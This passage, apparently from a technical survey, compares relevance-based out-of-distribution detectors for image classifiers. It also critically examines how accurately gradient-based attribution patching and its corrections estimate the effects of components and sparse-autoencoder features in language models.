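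Ahn and colleagues call their unit score a Shapley value. That is nearly right here, though it would be a poor description in the middle of a network. The class score is a weighted sum of the units, so a unit contributes the same amount whichever other units are present. Ablation, gradient times activation, integrated gradients from zero and the Shapley value therefore all give the weight times the activation, and LINe takes the absolute value of that product. This is why replacing the simple gradient with integrated gradients gave identical detection results, although it took 11 times as long to compute.

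LINe also clips activations, replacing every value above a threshold with the threshold itself. An earlier method, ReAct, did this because unfamiliar images can produce abnormally high activations. Ahn and colleagues add that clipping helps because familiar images activate more units than unfamiliar ones, and clipping makes the score depend more on how many units are active than on how strongly they activate.

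The table shows what each step contributes on ImageNet, with the same network and test images as for DICE.

| Clipping | Unit mask | Weight mask | FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 58.41 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 44.88 |
| Yes | No | No | 35.40 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 26.88 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 23.19 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20.70 |

Clipping, which doesn't rank units, lowers the rate more than the two masks combined. When clipping is applied first, it lowers the rate by 23.0 points and the masks lower it by 14.7. When it is applied last, the figures are 24.2 and 13.5. Averaged over both orders, clipping accounts for 23.6 points of the 37.7-point reduction.

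The best setting on ImageNet removed only 10 percent of the units and 10 percent of the weights. Removing 30 percent of the weights instead raised the FPR95 from 20.70 to 28.43 percent. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar images, LINe's average FPR95 was 35.67 percent, about half that of the plain energy score. But LINe made detection worse on scenes from Places, where its FPR95 was 88.50 percent, compared with 79.20 percent without masking.

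### OPNP and removal at both ends

In *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) remove features from both ends of a ranking. Their method, OPNP, calculates each final-layer weight's sensitivity as the absolute gradient of the energy score with respect to that weight, averaged over the training images. A unit's sensitivity is the average over its outgoing weights. OPNP removes weights and units with sensitivity close to zero, because they are redundant, and those with exceptionally large sensitivity, because Chen and colleagues expect them to make the network generalise less well.

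The gradient has a simple form at this layer. Write aᵢ for a unit's activation and p for the probability of a class. For activations that are never negative, as in a ResNet-50,

sensitivity of a weight = average of p × aᵢ

The probabilities of all classes add up to one, so averaging over a unit's weights leaves

sensitivity of a unit = (average of aᵢ) / (number of classes)

OPNP therefore ranks units by mean activation. It does not use the units' weights, so a unit can rank high without contributing much to any class score.

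OPNP still works well. On the ImageNet test, removing units alone gave an FPR95 of 29.12 percent, removing weights alone gave 34.00, and removing both gave 25.93. Adding ReAct's clipping lowered this to 23.12. On a vision transformer, the plain energy score already gave 32.09, and OPNP lowered it to 25.19.

Removing high-sensitivity units helped more than removing low-sensitivity ones, which doesn't fit the idea that irrelevant units are the main source of noise. The most sensitive weights matter to classification. Removing the top 1 percent lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13 to 71.60 percent, while removing the bottom 40 percent lowers it only to 75.06 percent. The lost accuracy does no harm in practice, because the original layer still does the classifying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks a theoretical guarantee.

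Chen and colleagues chose OPNP's four cutoffs by grid search on 50,000 familiar and 50,000 unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images came from a larger version of ImageNet, not from the test collections, but someone installing a detector may not know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect, and so may not have suitable images for choosing the cutoffs.

### Removing the most sensitive features

In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) remove features that LINe would tend to keep. They assume that an unfamiliar image gets a high score by accident, from a few features, while a familiar image gets its score from many. Suppose two images both score 10. The familiar one gets 0.5 from each of 20 features, and the unfamiliar one gets 4 from each of two features and 0.5 from each of four others. Removing the two largest contributors leaves the familiar image with 9 and the unfamiliar one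 with 2.

For each image, the method finds the predicted class, computes the gradient of that class's score with respect to the features, and sets to zero the 5 percent of features with the largest absolute gradients. It then estimates the new class scores with a first-order approximation and uses them to compute the energy score. If the network's confidence has dropped sharply, the energy score falls below the threshold.

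The example removes the features that contribute most, but the method selects features by gradient alone, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Removing a feature with a negative gradient and a positive activation even raises the score. Gu and colleagues' proof that their choice is optimal doesn't resolve this mismatch, because the solution they derive moves every feature in proportion to its gradient instead of setting a few to zero.

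It is also unclear exactly where the method applies. Gu and colleagues mask the penultimate layer. If only a weighted sum follows that layer, the gradients are the predicted class's weights, so every image assigned to that class gets the same mask. The approximation would also be exact, but they report an average error in the energy score of 0.06 for familiar images and 0.10 for unfamiliar ones. A nonlinear step may therefore follow the masked features. The approximation would then need a gradient for every class score, but the single backward pass they describe gives only one.

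On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet-101, a convolutional network with many connections between layers, the method's FPR95 was 23.15 percent in the main comparison and 25.75 percent in later tests with apparently the same settings. The plain energy score's FPR95 was 68.45 percent. Removing the same number of features in three rounds, with new gradients each time, lowered the method's rate from 25.75 to 19.92 percent. Classification accuracy was 76.1 percent with the masked features and 77.4 percent with the full network.

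The ImageNet comparison is less reliable because several of the rival methods' results for ResNet-50 are identical to their results for MobileNetV2, a smaller network on which they do worse. The rivals therefore look weaker than in the earlier papers. Gradient Short-Circuit's four results for ResNet-50 average 24.9 percent, slightly better than OPNP but worse than LINe.

### Comparing patterns of relevance

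*NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance without removing any features. It divides each output of the network among the units of the penultimate layer, in proportion to how much each unit adds to that output, and sums over the classes. This gives each image a list of relevances, one for each unit. NERO reduces these lists to their main directions of variation, averages them for each class, and measures how far a new image is from the nearest class average. A large distance suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

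NERO also adjusts the distance using the relevance assigned to the final layer's constants, and multiplies the result by the total normalised activation of the least relevant units. DICE discards such units as noise, while NERO treats their activity as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Both approaches can be right, since activity that makes a class score less reliable can still be informative when measured separately.

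Chhetri and colleagues tested NERO on images from inside the digestive tract. In the Kvasir-v2 collection, three healthy landmarks were the familiar classes and the other five were unfamiliar. With a ResNet-18, NERO's FPR95 was 28.84 percent, compared with 35.44 for ODIN, the best of the ten rival methods on this measure. But ODIN had the higher AUROC, 91.77 against 90.76. There were only 600 familiar test images, so the threshold depends on the 30 with the worst scores, and a few unusual images could shift the FPR95 noticeably. On the more varied GastroVision collection, NERO mistook about three quarters of the unfamiliar images for familiar ones, whichever of the two networks it used.

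The closest thing to a control is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's activations with class averages and accounts for how the activations vary together. On Kvasir-v2 with the ResNet-18, its FPR95 was 54.06 percent, much worse than NERO's. With a small vision transformer, its FPR95 was 21.86 percent, compared with 18.96 percent for NERO, but its AUROC was better. Relevance therefore has no consistent advantage over activation, and the study includes no test with shuffled relevances.

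### Random masks and reversed rankings

If masking helped only by making the final layer smaller, a random mask would do as well as a ranked one. Sun and Li tested this, as did Gu and colleagues, and both groups also reversed their rankings. The table gives the FPR95 in percent.

| Method and familiar images | No mask | Random mask | Ranked mask | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, ImageNet | 58.41 | 76.28 | 34.75 | not reported |
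| DICE, CIFAR-10 | 26.55 | 62.12 | 20.83 | 91.87 |
| DICE, CIFAR-100 | 68.45 | 77.48 | 49.72 | 99.70 |
| Gradient Short-Circuit, CIFAR-100 | 68.45 | 45.32 | 25.75 | 62.18 |

The ranking clearly matters for DICE, because a random mask is worse than none. Contribution is a much better guide than weight size, since removing the smallest weights on ImageNet gave 52.81 percent. The sign of the contribution also matters, since keeping the most negative contributions along with the most positive on CIFAR-100 gave 59.93 percent instead of 49.72. Chen and colleagues compared OPNP with random removal and removal by size, using the best percentage for each, and reported that OPNP led by 16.68 points on SUN and 18.95 on Places.

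In the last row, removing a random 5 percent of features lowers the FPR95 by 23 points, which is harder to believe. That would be 17 of the 342 units in Sun and Li's DenseNet-101, and it is unclear why removing them should help so much. Elsewhere, Gu and colleagues give 80.13 percent as the result without masking, but that is the figure for the softmax score, not the energy score. The ranked mask still beats the random one, but the size of its advantage needs an independent check.

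It is less clear that a more refined ranking helps. With clipping, LINe's weight mask gave 23.19 percent and DICE's gave 27.25 percent. But LINe's mask also depends on the predicted class and removes far fewer weights, so the ranking may not explain the difference. OPNP's unit mask, which amounts to ranking units by mean activation, did better than DICE's ranking by contribution.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improve detection without ranking units by relevance or discarding any. They sort each training image's activations by size and average the sorted lists. For a new image, they give the most active unit the highest value on the averaged list, the next most active unit the second highest, and so on, so that images differ only in the order of their units.

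On ImageNet, this lowered the standard deviation of the energy score from 4.38 to 3.12 for familiar images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for unfamiliar ones. Detection improved even though the gap between the two groups' average scores narrowed slightly, from 4.85 to 4.39. Raising activations that were too low helped, as did lowering those that were too high. Sun and Li were therefore right that reducing variance can improve detection, but reducing it doesn't require finding the irrelevant units.

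### Against newer detectors

Guglielmo and Masana compared detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that includes unfamiliar images closely resembling the familiar classes. One of the detectors, SCALE, comes from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It multiplies all of an image's activations by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the strongest units, without removing any. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for networks trained on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

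| Network | Energy score alone | DICE | ReAct | SCALE | Ranked Activation Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.46 | 54.07 | 42.46 | 34.02 | 40.92 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93.29 | 95.30 | 64.06 | 76.53 | 45.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.48 | 65.23 | 66.15 | 89.52 | 55.19 |

SCALE is the best of these methods on ResNet-50 but does badly on the newer networks. Their penultimate activations can be negative, so the total can be close to zero or negative, and the scaling factor is then no longer meaningful. Ranked Activation Shift avoids this problem and has no settings to tune, while the other three methods used settings chosen using unfamiliar images.

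Xu and colleagues concluded that removing activations harms detection and scaling them improves it. Guglielmo and Masana found that the condition behind this conclusion does not hold for three of OpenOOD's four main combinations of dataset and network. In those three, removal separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than scaling does at many cutoffs.

Measuring distance from class averages can work even better on newer networks. In a separate test with different trained networks, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 33.6 percent on ConvNeXt-B, and Ranked Activation Shift lowered it to 22.1 percent. On ResNet-50 it lowered the FPR95 only from 49.5 to 48.9 percent, so SCALE remains the better choice there.

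The comparison doesn't include LINe, OPNP, Gradient Short-Circuit or NERO. The first three did well on the four older collections of unfamiliar photographs. DICE also did well on those collections, beating the plain energy score by 24 points, but it trails that score by 4 points on OpenOOD with the same type of network.

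## Gradient estimates of interventions in language models

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. It is therefore a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". To find which components produced that answer, researchers usually use the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Anything that contributes equally to both scores cancels out, as in Leino and colleagues' comparison of sports cars and convertibles.

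The components are mostly attention heads and neurons in the MLPs, the small networks between attention steps that process each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

### Replacing an activation instead of deleting it

Activation patching runs the model on two matched prompts and copies one component's activation from the second run into the first. Write a for the activation on the original prompt, a′ for the activation on the other prompt, and δ for the difference a′ − a. The effect is

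Δ = S(a set to a′) − S

Patching is ablation with a reference value from a second prompt, except that the sign is reversed. The choice of second prompt determines what the test can detect. If an attention head signals that some name comes next, its output is nearly the same on two prompts that differ only in a name, so patching it has almost no effect, even though setting it to zero might ruin the prediction.

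Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the gradient g on the original prompt:

Δ ≈ g · δ

A head's activation is a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If a′ is zero, the estimate is the negative of gradient times activation.

Suppose the second prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. On the original prompt, "Mary" leads "John" by 3. One head outputs (2, 1) on the original prompt and (−1, 1.5) on the second, so δ is (−3, 0.5). If the gradient of the lead is (0.4, −0.2), the estimate is −3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −1.3. Finding the exact effect requires running the original prompt again with the head's output overwritten by (−1, 1.5). If the lead drops to 1.2, the exact effect is −1.8, so the estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude.

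Exact measurement needs a new forward pass for each component at each token position. *AtP* reports 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all of them.

### Weak agreement, good circuits

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves. On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the R² between the estimated and exact effects was only 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52).

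The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which doesn't support the study's conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation was 0.52, so the ratio was about 1, meaning that the estimated and exact effects were about equally spread out. The study has better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying connections. As their activations were moved gradually towards the values from the other prompt, the score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient predicted too large a change.

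Even so, keeping the connections with the highest estimates worked well for recovering circuits that earlier researchers had mapped by hand. A circuit is the part of a model that carries out a given task. On two of three tasks, the estimates separated connections inside the circuit from those outside it better than ACDC did, a method that removes connections one at a time using exact patching. On the name task, only six connections outside the circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25.

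These results are compatible because the second test requires only that circuit connections rank above the others. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of three and still put a connection on the correct side of the cutoff. The hand-made circuits are also imperfect, so recovering them isn't the same as predicting exact effects. Running ACDC on the connections that attribution patching had selected improved the result further.

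The choice of output also matters for gradient estimates. ACDC was designed for the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence can't be negative and is zero for the unpatched model, so its gradient at that point is zero for every connection. Mozer and Smolensky had a similar problem with the squared error.

### Two ways to miss an important component

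Overestimates are easy to correct by running exact patching on the highest-ranked components. Underestimates are more serious because nobody checks the components at the bottom of the list. *AtP* identifies two causes of underestimates.

Gradient estimates can be far too small when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. When only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. For example, a score of 6 might give a weight of 0.998, where the slope is only 0.0025. If patching the key lowers the score to −2, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88, about 45 times as much.

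The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, many of the components that the plain estimate missed were keys and queries whose patching greatly changed the attention weights.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11 percent, the estimated total is about 0 and the component falls to the bottom of the ranking.

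The GradDrop method repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect in the example passes through only one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2. The other estimates are 0, so the final score is 2/11, or 0.18. This is close to 0.2 only by coincidence, but the component is no longer at the bottom of the ranking.

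GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects largely cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths. GradDrop was less useful when scores were averaged over many prompts, because a given component's effects rarely cancel on all of them.

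AtP\* combines both fixes. It can still miss components, so the paper suggests patching random groups of the low-ranked ones. If groups that contain a component change the output about as much as groups without it, that component probably has little effect.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a more general correction. They expand the exact effect one term further:

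Δ = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation, and δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, which keeps a similar term, the correction includes the second derivatives for pairs of activations within a component.

The reliability score compares the new term with the first-order estimate:

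R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |g · δ|)

If the second-order term in the name-swap example is −0.4, the corrected estimate is −1.7, close to the exact value of −1.8. R is then 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31. An R near 0 suggests that the first-order estimate is accurate, while an R near 1 means that the second-order term is about as large as the first-order estimate.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 helps to detect repeated names. Over 50 name-swap prompts, its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching gave 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. R was (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, which correctly flagged this head. But the actual error was 3.4 times the attribution patching estimate, so R underestimated it. The correction recovered only 39 percent of the effect that attribution patching missed.

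The remainder is large when the patch is large, so the multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each. Suppose the score is a³ and the patch raises a from 1 to 2, so the exact effect is 7. The slope alone gives 3, and adding the curvature gives 6. Using two steps gives 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75. Doubling the number of steps reduces the error from 1 to 0.25, which is consistent with Zhang and Wang's proof that the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

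### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from the rest of the network rather than the component's own nonlinearity. For neurons, they compared the curvature of the whole network with that of the activation function, which converts a neuron's input into its output. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750 percent.

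The comparison is less informative than it looks. Write z for the neuron's input, f for its activation function and S for the score. By the chain rule, the curvature of the score with respect to z is

S′ × f″ + S″ × f′²

where S′ and S″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The local part is S′ × f″, but Zhang and Wang use f″ alone. Without S′, which converts a change in the neuron into a change in the score, f″ is in the wrong units. A poor correlation and a failed correction are then unsurprising.

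Their other results suggest that for neurons most of the error *is* local. Replacing a neuron's input has the same true effect as replacing its output with the corresponding value, but the estimates differ because working from the output handles the activation function exactly. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 percent for estimates from the input and 4.3 percent for estimates from the output. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4 and 6.2 percent. Taking the gradient at the output is also more accurate than applying the second-order correction at the input, which left errors of 11.7 and 15.6 percent. *AtP* uses neuron outputs for this reason.

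The claim holds almost by definition for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which is computed after the softmax, so any nonlinearity that matters comes later.

### Error rates from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

The table below gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the year task, the model completes phrases such as "from the year 1742 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. In the fact task, it completes factual statements. In both tasks, the second prompt has a random token in one position.

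| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M), names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 (124M), years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
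| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The correction works very well for names on GPT-2 and Llama but hardly helps with facts. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error because the patches are too large for the approximation.

Some of the remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But for names on Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3 percent with 10 steps and 18.5 percent with 35. This suggests that the estimates and the exact effects were calculated differently in some way. The errors of around 40 percent or more for facts could have the same cause.

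The plain estimate is already good for a typical head. Its median error over all heads was between 4 and 8 percent in the four models for which Zhang and Wang report it, and the correction lowered the median to about 1 percent or less.

Reducing the errors barely improved the overall ranking. Kendall's correlation between the estimated and exact rankings of all heads ranged from 0.35 for names on Pythia-410M to 0.72 for facts on Gemma-2-2B. The one-step correction never changed this correlation by more than 0.015. Many heads have tiny effects, and their order may be mostly noise.

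The improvements are clearer near the top of the ranking. On the year task, attribution patching found 70.1 percent of GPT-2's five most important heads, and the five-step correction found 83.2 percent. On the name task, the one-step correction raised the overlap with the true top 20 from 95 to 100 percent, a difference of one head. This must be head 11 in layer 4, which belongs in the top 20 but had been ranked 27th. The same head accounts for the whole improvement in the top 15 and the top 26. Because the name-task improvement comes from a single head, it illustrates the method well but is little evidence of how often the correction helps.

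### What the correction costs

Computing the correction doesn't require writing out H, which would be huge. Taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result gives Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ gives the correction. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching alone.

Zhang and Wang recommend calculating R for every head and correcting only those above a threshold. On GPT-2, they report 97 percent of the benefit for 28 percent of the computation. But R contains the correction, so calculating R for every head already includes calculating every correction. Screening saves computation only if it selects heads for a slower method, such as the multi-step version or exact patching. It also produces many false positives. On a mixture of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent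 of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of flagged estimates were that far off.

Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for both the five-step correction and integrated gradients with ten steps. Yet they ran the five-step correction on Llama-3.1-8B and call integrated gradients infeasible there, at about 25 GPU-days per task. They say this is because one calculation can correct all heads together.

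Correcting the heads' estimates together adds the effects of interactions between heads. Suppose S = a₁ × a₂, and both activations are 1 on the original prompt and 2 on the other. Patching a₁ alone raises the score by 1, which equals the gradient estimate. The joint calculation adds ½ to this estimate because it also changes a₂. The low errors for names suggest either that such interactions were small or that the experiments corrected heads separately.

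Zhang and Wang state that their method covers changes to single tokens and that they tested it only on models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also warn that a circuit can be incomplete or contain unnecessary parts even if the scores for its components are accurate.

### Changing the gradient or measuring its errors

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a term from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions. In practice, the backward pass treats attention weights and the scaling factors of normalisation layers as constants. The method needs the same number of passes as attribution patching.

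On 100 name-swap pairs, RelP raised the correlation with exact patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large to 0.956, from 0.006 with attribution patching. The 0.006 may exaggerate how inaccurate attribution patching is, because a few large errors can greatly lower a Pearson correlation, and the first MLP layer is known to cause problems. RelP improved the estimates for attention outputs much less, and its rules have to be chosen for each type of network.

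Zhang and colleagues found that many of the errors in gradient estimates on a prompt have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a small sample of components exactly by patching them, then adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. It uses the rest of its budget to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons each, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

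That helps someone who needs the size of each effect, but adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate can't change their signed order. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, learning each head's average error from earlier prompts reduced the error in its estimated average effect by 75 to 79 percent. But for names on Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure made the error 52 percent larger. The procedure relies mostly on prompts where a head's estimate was large, and the estimate's errors on those prompts may not be typical.

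### Ranking the features of a sparse autoencoder

The same scores can rank features that aren't single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each v is the learned direction of a feature and each f is that feature's strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength, so most features are zero on any given input.

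The gradient for a feature is g · v, the dot product of the score's gradient with respect to the activations (g) and the feature's direction (v). If g is (0.5, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the gradient is −0.5. Removing the feature when its strength is 3 should change the score by −0.5 × (0 − 3), or +1.5. One backward pass gives this estimate for every feature.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used these scores on Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as activations in each list. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so the paper used integrated gradients with ten steps. In the task of choosing singular or plural verbs, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed for half of it. This comparison somewhat favors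 the features, because their count includes the autoencoders' errors, each of which can hold a lot of information.

Marks and colleagues use "neurons" to mean single coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers studied the neurons inside the MLPs. The poor results that Marks and colleagues report for neurons therefore don't contradict the more favourable findings of 2026.

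### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then used the ranking to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone.

They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss and ranked the features by this estimate. Of these, 67 passed the threshold. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession and removed them. They call this procedure SHIFT. The table shows accuracy in percent on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the gender column, 50 means the answers are unrelated to gender.

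| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

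Even after retraining on the original biased data, the classifier didn't go back to relying on gender. The removed features evidently held most of the information it had used to recognise gender.

The ranking correctly identified features the classifier relied on, but most of them were irrelevant to the task, so a person still had to decide which ones the classifier should use.

Marks and colleagues take the equal profession accuracy of the second and fourth rows as evidence that their judgements were good. But each set contains 55 of the same 67 features, so the two share at least 43. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would have been a better control. The comparison with neurons isn't quite fair either. If it takes far more neurons than features to do the same job, removing 55 of each doesn't remove equal amounts of information.

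Newer results suggest that the simple estimate is often good enough for these features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 and found that attribution patching had a correlation with the exact effects of 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. The second-order correction reduced the average error by more than 80 percent, but with correlations that high it can hardly change the ranking of the largest effects. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the verb experiment and found that RelP selected features about as well as integrated gradients, without its ten steps.

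### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Some methods train a direction so that patching it changes the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that patching such a direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state it belongs to. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method of this kind, typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching on one benchmark.

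The first-order estimate shows how patching part of a state can change the score more than patching all of it. If g is (2, −1) and δ is (1, 1), patching the whole state changes the score by 2 − 1 = 1. Patching only the first number changes it by 2, because the second no longer subtracts 1. A method that rewards larger effects will tend to find such parts, whether or not they represent the concept better. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

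Sparse autoencoder features can score higher than the whole activation in the same way, although their training doesn't reward large effects. The first-order scores of the features and the error term add up to the score of the whole activation, and some of them can be negative. A feature that scores 2 in a layer that scores 1 may be important, but the scores of the other features and the error term must add up to −1.
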